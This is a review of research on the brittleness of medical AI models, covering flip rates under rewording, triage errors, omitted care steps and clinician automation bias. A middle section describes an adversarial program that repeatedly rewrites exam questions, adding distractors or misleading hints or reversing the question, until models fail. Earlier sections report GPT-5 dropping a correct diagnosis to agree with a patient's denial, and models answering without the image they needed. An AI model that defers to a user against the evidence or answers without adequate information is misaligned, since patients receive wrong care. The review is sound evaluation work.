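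The models were no more suggestible when questions used plain language than when they used technical language. The team, for example, reworded a question about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for uterine carcinosarcoma as "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?". But the models received the same trial summaries with both versions. In ordinary use, a chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different studies for the vaguer question.

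A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, rewording had no measurable effect on the accuracy of four pathology systems, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Accuracy stays the same if, for example, ten correct answers out of 100 become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the task varied.

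The *flip rate* avoids this problem by counting only the losses, as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a perturbation. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) used it to test seven models in June 2026. They presented 240 cases once in clean clinical prose and once in a form closer to a real conversation. Depending on the case, the second version contained irrelevant detail, everyday language, strong emotion, events out of order, a different patient background, or a patient who contradicted the medical findings.

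On the clean cases, five of the seven models correctly identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. The four largest models stayed reliable on this task under stress, each with a flip rate of 5.1%. They differed more when the patient contradicted the findings:

| Model | Flip rate when the patient contradicts the findings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.3% |
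| DeepSeek | 5.9% |

In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 diagnosed the clean version of the case correctly but abandoned that diagnosis in the version with the denial. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards agreeable answers. That is plausible, but they did not compare GPT-5 with a version that lacked this training. The evidence is also limited because GPT-5 reversed only nine correct answers, and the difference from DeepSeek only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.039). In five of the nine cases, however, the three other large models all kept the correct answer, so those five could still be diagnosed correctly.

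Emotional language affected the models in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues scored each answer on how much of the relevant information it contained, how little irrelevant information it contained, and how concise it was. When patients used emotional language, GPT-5's score fell by 39.0%, while DeepSeek's rose by 24.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 39.7%. A hospital that tested only one of these models would learn little about how the others respond to emotional language.

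A low flip rate does not always mean a model is safe. Qwen-Int4, a model compressed to run on cheaper computers, had a flip rate of 5.3% on the contradictory cases, slightly lower than DeepSeek's. But when the cases contained irrelevant detail, it scored only 1.06 for extracting information, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues conclude that its judgements were "absent, not stable". This goes too far, since Qwen-Int4 got 39 of the 40 clean urgency cases right and reversed only one of them under stress. Its low extraction score could also partly reflect long-winded answers. But the general warning is correct, because a model that extracts little of what a patient says will not respond to something important the patient says.

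Medical training did not reliably make models less brittle. After developers trained Qwen3-8B further on medical text, its flip rate on the contradictory cases rose from 27.3% to 50.0% (14 of 28 correct answers). But MedGemma, another medical model, was the most stable of the five models that Gourabathina and colleagues compared. So a buyer cannot assume that a medical model is more or less brittle than a general one.

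### What a search for failures can measure

In these tests, the researchers decided in advance how to alter each question. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead built a program that searches for an alteration that makes a model fail. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's weaknesses.

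The team first tested 16 models on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86%. It fell to 80% when the team told the models that more than one option might be correct, although four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, still scored above 90%. The team then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The program altered a question and used the model's answer to choose the next alteration, for up to five rounds. It could, for instance, add a distracting story or reverse the question to ask which treatment was *not* suitable.

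By the end, a median of 94% of the initially correct answers had become wrong. The most resilient model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. Reversing the question was the most effective single method, with an average success rate of 60%. A model that fails on a reversed question is under-sensitive, because the new question has a different correct answer.

Pan and colleagues also used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a test with marking criteria written by doctors. The best model, o3, scored only 42% before any attack. The program then tried to make each model fail criteria it had initially met, such as telling the user to go to an emergency department. It succeeded in more than 70% of attempts against each of the six best models. o3's higher initial score gave it no advantage, so HealthBench scores were a poor guide to which of these models would withstand the attacks.

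These are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Suppose each alteration has an independent chance *p* of causing an error. The chance of at least one error in five rounds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If *p*, the chance of failing a single attempt, is 21%, the model fails at least one of five independent attempts on 69% of questions. If *p* is 43%, it does so on 94%. Repeated attempts alone can therefore turn a moderate failure rate into a very high one. The program was also more effective than five independent attempts because it learned from each answer. Nearly all the models failed within three rounds.

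Even the failure rate for a single round would not apply to ordinary patients, because they do not choose their words to defeat the model. Wording chosen to defeat the model differs from ordinary wording much as a calculated change to an X-ray differs from random noise of the same size. To estimate how often rewording causes errors in practice, researchers would need a representative sample of real questions, with each wording weighted by how often people use it.

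The search still shows that a model that usually answers a question correctly can get it wrong after only a few alterations, and it gives developers specific failures to correct. It also allows a fair comparison between models tested with the same attacker. Pan and colleagues suggest that the models' high exam scores may reflect superficial memorisation. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit a model that has the medical knowledge but answers wrongly when given misleading hints. Doctors might find some of the altered questions confusing too, so some failures may not be brittleness.

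In a separate test of bias, the program added one sentence to a case, such as an appeal to authority or a reference to a recent patient. This changed the models' recommendations in 81.1% of cases on average. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so in only about 24%. These rates also come from a search for the most effective version of each change, but the contrast suggests that a misleading hint about the diagnosis or treatment is more dangerous than a change in how the patient speaks. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4o usually accepted a clinician's wrong suggestion.

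### Are the tested models out of date?

One objection is that most of these results describe old models. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the physician comparison of September 2026, came out in 2024, and the most resilient model in the red-teaming paper of July 2026 came out in 2025. Designing a study, recruiting doctors and publishing the results can take longer than it takes a developer to replace its model. Someone who opens a chatbot today will probably not get any of the versions that researchers have tested most thoroughly.

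The objection is strong against the exact figures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which it introduced in ChatGPT in June 2026, is better than earlier models at recognising emergencies, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. Doctors led the evaluation, but it was the company's own. A model can also give better answers on average without giving stable ones. In the triage benchmark, GPT-4o slightly outscored the physicians on the original cases but was less stable than they were after the cases were rewritten.

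*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (August 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, by altering the text that accompanied MRI images or the order of the images. The model changed between 9.3% and 28.4% of its answers, depending on the type of scan and the alteration. Reversing the image order had the largest effect, although a radiologist can scroll through a scan in either direction. Rewording the text changed 14.0% of the answers on one type of scan and 12.5% on the other.

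Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, changed fewer answers than GPT-5.4 in all of these comparisons. But when the researchers shuffled the images in three random orders and averaged the results, GPT-5.4 changed fewer answers than Gemini on both types of scan (8.5% compared with 8.8% on one, and 12.2% compared with 18.5% on the other). Each comparison involved only about 90 cases, so the test is better evidence that both models were unstable than that one was more stable than the other. Some of the answers might also have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question again, as the framing experiment by Yun and colleagues suggests.

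GPT-5 was far more accurate than GPT-4o on questions with images, but when the image was missing, GPT-5 guessed where GPT-4o had usually refused to answer. A new model can therefore be more accurate than its predecessor and still be more likely to answer without the information it needs.

Old versions can also stay in use. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still running Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out, and a hospital that runs a language model on its own computers may be slow to replace it. Many hospitals would choose a small or compressed model to save money, and the smaller Qwen models had some of the worst results in the tests by Shen and colleagues. For these hospitals, tests of older or smaller models may be more relevant than tests of the latest one.

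The newest models may fail less often but in ways that are harder to find. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test in which leading models handled questions about children's symptoms correctly almost every time but gave dangerous advice on some clusters of questions. This is a brief second-hand summary and weak evidence alone, but the hip-fracture model from Adelaide showed the same pattern: it performed excellently overall but missed more of the subtle fractures. If a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and its ten errors all concern the same emergency, a tester who samples 50 questions at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

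## What kinds of error follow, and which of them are dangerous?

The danger of a model's mistakes depends on their kind as well as their number. The table lists seven kinds of error that brittle models make. These kinds overlap. For example, the model that relied on chest drains missed disease mainly in one subgroup, the untreated patients.

| Error | Usual cause | Likely harm | Who could notice |
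|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | A threshold that is too high, or a form of the disease that was rare in training | Late treatment or none | Often nobody until the patient gets worse |
| False alarm | A threshold that is too low, or a condition that has become rarer | Needless tests and worry; staff start to ignore alerts | The clinician who follows up the alert |
| Confident answer on unfamiliar input | No check that the input resembles the training data | Wrong care without a second look | A clinician who knows the model's limits |
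| Different answers to equivalent cases | Scores close to the threshold, or irrelevant details that affect the score | Care that depends on chance | Anyone who runs the same case twice |
| No response to a worsening patient | Too few extreme readings in the training data | Delayed rescue | The nurse or doctor at the bedside |
| Repeated failure in one subgroup | A shortcut, or too few such patients in training | One group suffers most of the misses | An analyst who compares results by group |
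| Omission of a needed step | An answer that covers the question but not the rest of the patient's care | A missed test, treatment or follow-up visit | A specialist who knows what a full plan contains |

False alarms are the easiest errors to notice because each one gives staff a patient to check. If a chatbot misses a heart attack and tells the person to stay at home, no clinician sees the case until the person seeks help, perhaps at a hospital where staff know nothing about the chatbot. A hospital that judges a tool by staff complaints will therefore learn more about its false alarms than its misses.

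### Four faults that make errors more dangerous

In their 2019 safety framework, Challen and colleagues list four short-term problems with clinical models. One is distribution shift, which they note developers sometimes introduce deliberately. When a disease is rare, developers may add copies of the sick cases or leave out some healthy ones, because many models learn better from roughly equal numbers of each. Unless they correct the model's probabilities for the real prevalence, as described earlier, the model over-diagnoses the disease.

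A second problem is insensitivity to impact, where the model does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. Challen and colleagues describe a comparison in which dermatologists and a neural network both struggled to tell harmless moles from melanoma. The dermatologists chose to "err on the side of caution" and over-diagnosed melanoma, but not less dangerous conditions. Judging them on accuracy would have penalised this caution, even though it protected patients.

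Nobody can inspect the reasons for a black-box model's prediction, so a fault in the training data may go unnoticed until the model has been in use for a long time. Heat maps help somewhat with images. For other data, finding such a fault takes careful statistical analysis of how the model's output changes with its inputs.

The framework's fourth problem is an unsafe failure mode, in which a model gives an answer despite having too little information or confidence. For example, it may predict a low risk because important data are missing. The intensive care models of Pias and colleagues could fail this way. When nobody had measured a vital sign, the software gave the neural networks a value from the normal range and a marker showing that it was not a real measurement. A network that learned to ignore the marker would treat an unexamined patient as healthy. Challen and colleagues recommend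 that a model make no prediction in such cases.

These faults can combine. A model may label an unfamiliar scan "low risk" with high confidence, and a busy clinician who usually finds the model reliable may then stop looking for disease.

### Why accuracy hides danger

Suppose two models each screen the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 10 | 45 |
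| Ill patients missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Cost if a miss counts as 20 false alarms | 810 | 145 |

Both models make 50 errors, so their accuracy is the same. Even a program that called everyone healthy would be 95% accurate. To see the difference, a hospital can give each error a cost:

cost = (*r* × misses) + false alarms

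Here *r* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. With *r* = 20, model A's errors are as bad as 20 × 40 + 10 = 810 false alarms, and model B's are as bad as 20 × 5 + 45 = 145. The errors of the program that calls everyone healthy are as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

Model B is better than model A for any *r* above 1, so people can choose between them without agreeing on an exact figure. Closer choices do depend on *r*. Suppose model C misses only two patients but raises 150 false alarms, giving it an accuracy of only 84.8%. Its weighted errors total 190 when *r* is 20, which is worse than model B, but it becomes the better choice once *r* exceeds 35.

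The ratio also determines the best threshold. If a patient's true risk is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from flagging the patient and *r* × *p* from not flagging. Flagging does less expected harm when *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 4.8% for *r* = 20. Conversely, the threshold of 0.22 in the intensive care study implies that a missed death is only about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio resulted from the statistical measures Pias and colleagues used to pick the threshold; they did not choose it.

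A developer should not set the ratio alone, because it is a judgement about harm. It should be agreed with patients, who suffer the missed diseases and needless tests, clinicians, who know what usually follows each error, and hospital managers, who know how many alerts their staff can handle. Each use of the model needs its own ratio, since a false alarm that leads to a second look at an X-ray does far less harm than one that leads to surgery. The groups should agree on these ratios before seeing the test results, so that nobody can pick the ratio that favours a particular product.

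Some public tests already penalize dangerous errors more heavily. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives a language model 7 penalty points for failing to escalate a seriously ill patient and 1 for escalating a patient needlessly. It also counts a miss if the model flags only a minor condition in a seriously ill patient.

### Patients made worse on a computer

A lower threshold helps only if sicker patients get higher scores. Pias and colleagues tested this with 177,507 artificial intensive care cases. They changed one vital sign in a healthy patient's record, as described earlier, or several together. In a smaller test, they made readings worsen gradually over 48 hours. The table shows how often each model's predicted risk of death was high enough to raise an alert.

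| Test | Logistic regression | Simpler neural network | Channel-wise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual worsening | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The logistic regression did worst when several vital signs were abnormal because its predicted risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily as a reading increases. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, but the model gave temperature a negative weight, so a higher temperature always lowered the predicted risk. Thirteen of its 17 measurements had negative weights. When the team made six vital signs dangerously high at once, the predicted risk was lower than for the healthy patient in every case.

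The team created the worsening patients using the same kind of gradient as an adversarial attack. They calculated which changes would move the simpler neural network's prediction fastest towards death and applied them in small steps. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 resulting patients were at high risk. This method favoured the simpler network because it tested the models on changes to which that network already responded.

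Another test varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye, speech and movement responses from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). The channel-wise network assigned almost no risk to 15 combinations of responses that indicate severe brain injury, while the logistic regression assigned every severe combination a risk of at least 0.3. The logistic regression was the simplest model and the safest for brain injury, although it was the worst for several abnormal vital signs.

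Pias and colleagues then retrained the simpler network with added artificial cases of death, or with more weight on the real ones, but neither change helped much. Giving more weight to deaths is one way to make a model take account of harm, as Challen and colleagues advise, but the model still cannot learn a danger that its training cases rarely show. Most readings in these records were near the middle of the range, and the patients who died had similar average readings to those who survived.

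The paper's headline result is that the models failed to recognise "66% of the injuries". "Injuries" is misleading because most of the artificial patients had abnormal vital signs and no stated injury. The figure measures how often a model rated an artificial patient's risk too low to raise an alert. The team does not explain in the main text how it calculated the figure. It does report that, on average, the three models missed 63.5% of the patients with steadily abnormal readings and 56% of those who gradually worsened, so a different mix of cases would have changed the overall figure.

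The figure also doesn't measure the share of real deaths that the models would miss. Nearly all the artificial cases came from five patients' records, so the 177,507 cases provide much less evidence than that many separate patients would. The result is still strong evidence of under-sensitivity, because a model that lowers its risk estimate when six vital signs become dangerous has learned something false.

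The team found similar gaps in models that predict five-year survival in breast cancer, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers labelled every artificial patient with a grade 2, 3 or 4 tumour as unlikely to survive. In the real records, 2,362 of the 3,002 patients with grade 4 tumours were alive after five years, so a model that raised no alert for most such patients may often have been right.

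Pias and colleagues warn that making a model more robust could make it even less responsive. One common measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant *L*, the smallest number for which

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

A small *L* prevents noise from changing the prediction much, but it also limits the effect of real changes. Suppose the predicted risk can change by at most 0.01 for each breath per minute. If a patient with a predicted risk of 0.05 slows from 16 breaths a minute to 6, the predicted risk can rise only to 0.15, still below the alert threshold of 0.22.

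### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

A missed emergency is especially dangerous when a patient uses a tool without a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer tool from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 short written cases. They wrote 16 versions of each case by varying the patient's race and sex, any barriers to care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms.

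For each of the 960 resulting cases, the tool had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers. The tool under-triaged emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also recommended unnecessary visits in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home.

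The 52% comes from only four vignettes, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool missed no emergencies in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. A reviewer pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that the 960 responses were not 960 real stress tests, because most of the variations barely affected the advice.

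The 11.7-fold rise in odds that epocrates reported from this study also needs correcting, because it covers any change in advice in borderline cases, not only changes towards less urgent care. The share of changed answers rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the patient mentioned another person's opinion. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care.

The tool also responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. For one patient, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, which do not make such a patient safer.

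In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave one standard version of each vignette to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first used the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, and then reworded each case as a patient might write it. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes counted as under-triage. A range means that the two language models that classified the prose answers disagreed.

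| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, prose answer | Six models, patient's wording, letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
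| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same models therefore appeared to miss 17%, 21% or 50% of emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked. All the prose answers that counted as errors fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category, but many included advice to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. This is reasonable if the patient follows it, and a conversation would allow a follow-up question about the results.

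The correct answer for asthma is also in dispute. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department immediately. The three physicians in the original study did, citing clinical guidelines. If the reviewer is right, most of the 33 answers originally counted as errors were correct.

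The replication is good evidence that 52% is not a general rate of missed emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product. ChatGPT Health had also under-triaged asthma patients with worrying measurements, while all six other models, given the same prompt, sent those patients to the emergency department.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on respiratory questions, reported under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 high-risk responses.

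### Harm from what an answer leaves out

A triage test examines one decision, but a medical plan can contain many. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version adds ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Specialists judged that the changes in these variants should not affect the advice.

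The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, and three physicians rated each on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. An error is severe if the action is rated 9 or 1 and all three physicians agree. Language models then compared each answer with the list, and they agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

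In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grading software found no errors in GPT-5.5's answer.

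The main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of needed actions that it includes. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs one action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and one with a weight of 1. A plan that leaves out only the most important action includes three of the four, but its recall is just 17/41, or 41%. The final score, called F1, is

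F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers chose weights at which small changes had little effect on the models' ranking. They did not derive the weights from patients' or doctors' views of harm, so the weights do not show that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one.

In the 2026 version, 20 language models and four clinical tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, generally did better than the general-purpose models, and their scores held up better across the variants. Companies now advertise their results. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its LiSA tool had the top F1 score, 86.15%, and *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study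 of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) promotes a rival product.

The scoring probably overstates omissions. The software often marked a step as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But a missing step is harder to spot than a wrong one, because an incomplete plan can look complete.

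In April 2026, the researchers also had 101 US physicians write plans for some of the cases. The physicians scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out useful steps that its answers included.

### Why potential harm is not a rate of injury

A benchmark can measure how often advice would be dangerous if someone followed it exactly. *First, do NOHARM* warns that its figures are not "real-world clinical event rates". A control that recommended nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, because every essential step counted as missing. In practice, doctors would still treat these patients without the AI's advice, so the 37% is not an estimate of how many would be injured.

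To estimate injuries, researchers would also need to know how often people follow the bad advice and how often doing so causes serious harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a potentially severe error. If doctors act on 20% of those answers without correcting them, ten patients receive the wrong care. If one in ten of them suffers serious harm, the injury rate is 0.1%, while the benchmark's rate of potentially severe errors is 5%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will differ between settings.

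The written cases may also be easier or harder than ordinary ones. The Stanford questions were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, which could make errors more common than in routine care. But the researchers added missing details to the cases, which could make errors less common than with real patients, who often leave out important symptoms. A patient who asks a chatbot at home may also have no doctor to correct the answer.

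## Do clinicians catch the errors, and have patients been harmed?

Having a clinician make the final decision protects patients from a model's errors only if the clinician has time to examine the case, has information that does not come from the model, and can see some sign that the model is wrong. Hospitals and developers often cite the clinician's role when people raise concerns about these errors.

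*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes AI Clinician, an experimental sepsis system from Imperial College London. It recommends doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs every four hours, using 48 items from the patient's electronic record. The record does not fully capture a patient's fluid balance, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who already has too much. A doctor at the bedside can see the swelling and reject the recommendation, but one who checks it only against the same record may have no reason to object.

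### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for evidence against it. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians some advice that is deliberately wrong.

In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw a model's rating for each diagnosis, and half of them also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models deliberately trained to use shortcuts, such as predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The first three results below come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased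 AI, despite explanations*, and the fourth from the *JAMA* paper.

| What clinicians saw | Change from about 73% accuracy unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The difference between the two biased arms was not statistically significant. Some heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but most clinicians apparently did not recognise this as a sign of error. Without heat maps, the harm from the biased models was almost four times the benefit from the standard model. If a model behaved like the biased ones in more than about a fifth of cases and like the standard one in the rest, clinicians would on average do worse with it than without it (0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0.8 × 2.9). However, these were written cases, and clinicians who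 used one tool for months might learn when it tends to be wrong.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from AI errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

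| Radiologists | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap reflects both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product.

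A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms from AI affect people reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but both experiments suggest that when a hospital buys a tool to support junior staff, those staff are the least able to catch its errors.

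Clinicians also follow bad advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Warning staff to distrust computers may therefore do little, because part of the problem is that clinicians defer to any confident suggestion. A brittle model can repeat the same bad suggestion at every hospital that uses it.

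### Language models that cite their sources

Some medical chatbots list sources so that doctors can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use such citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer from the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own.

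Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the outcome depended heavily on the citations:

- When the physician judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
- When the physician judged that at least one passage supported it, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%).

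No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians mistook relevance for proof, since a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the claim. But physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Only an experiment that assigns good and bad citations at random could separate the two explanations. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering.

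A more direct warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial from 2026 in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases and had access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

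The trial supports the idea that clinicians need a visible sign of error, but it cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the coloured rating made the difference. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was also more useful than it would be with a tool that rarely fails. If the three rating models share the first model's mistake, the rating will be green despite the error.

Evidence from real care is less alarming but less specific. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, checked for signs that doctors were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little guide to how doctors respond when the chatbot is wrong, because the analysis compared whole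 sets of notes rather than cases with a known error.

### Check everything or trust the tool

Habli and colleagues argue that making the clinician responsible for the final decision creates a dilemma. The clinician can either work out the best treatment independently every time and gain little from the tool, or accept its advice without checking and give up control of the decision.

The argument rests on two traditional conditions for moral responsibility: a person must control an action, and must sufficiently understand it and its likely consequences. A doctor who chooses whether to follow AI Clinician meets both conditions for that choice. But the doctor cannot control how the program reaches its recommendation and often cannot find out. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers, fully meets the two conditions for the system's decisions. They want judgements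 of responsibility to include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians.

Clinicians can check some cases more carefully than others. Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans and needs five minutes to read each one properly, or 500 minutes in total. If a tool marks 20 scans as doubtful, the radiologist could spend five minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest, which takes 180 minutes. This saves time without trusting the tool blindly, but it works only if the tool's errors are mostly among the 20. When a brittle model gives a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar scan, that scan will be among the 80 that get a quick look.

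Clinicians can also be too reluctant to accept a model's advice. In a 2024 trial of GPT-4, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to the model and 74% for those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who could consult it missed most of the possible gain. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial in which AI help improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Overriding a model more often therefore makes care safer only if clinicians reject its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

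### The legal cost of disagreeing

A doctor who disagrees with a model may also face greater legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments that Michael Bernstein of Brown University led with mock jurors. In the main experiment, from June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table combines brain bleed results from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

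| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had detected the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

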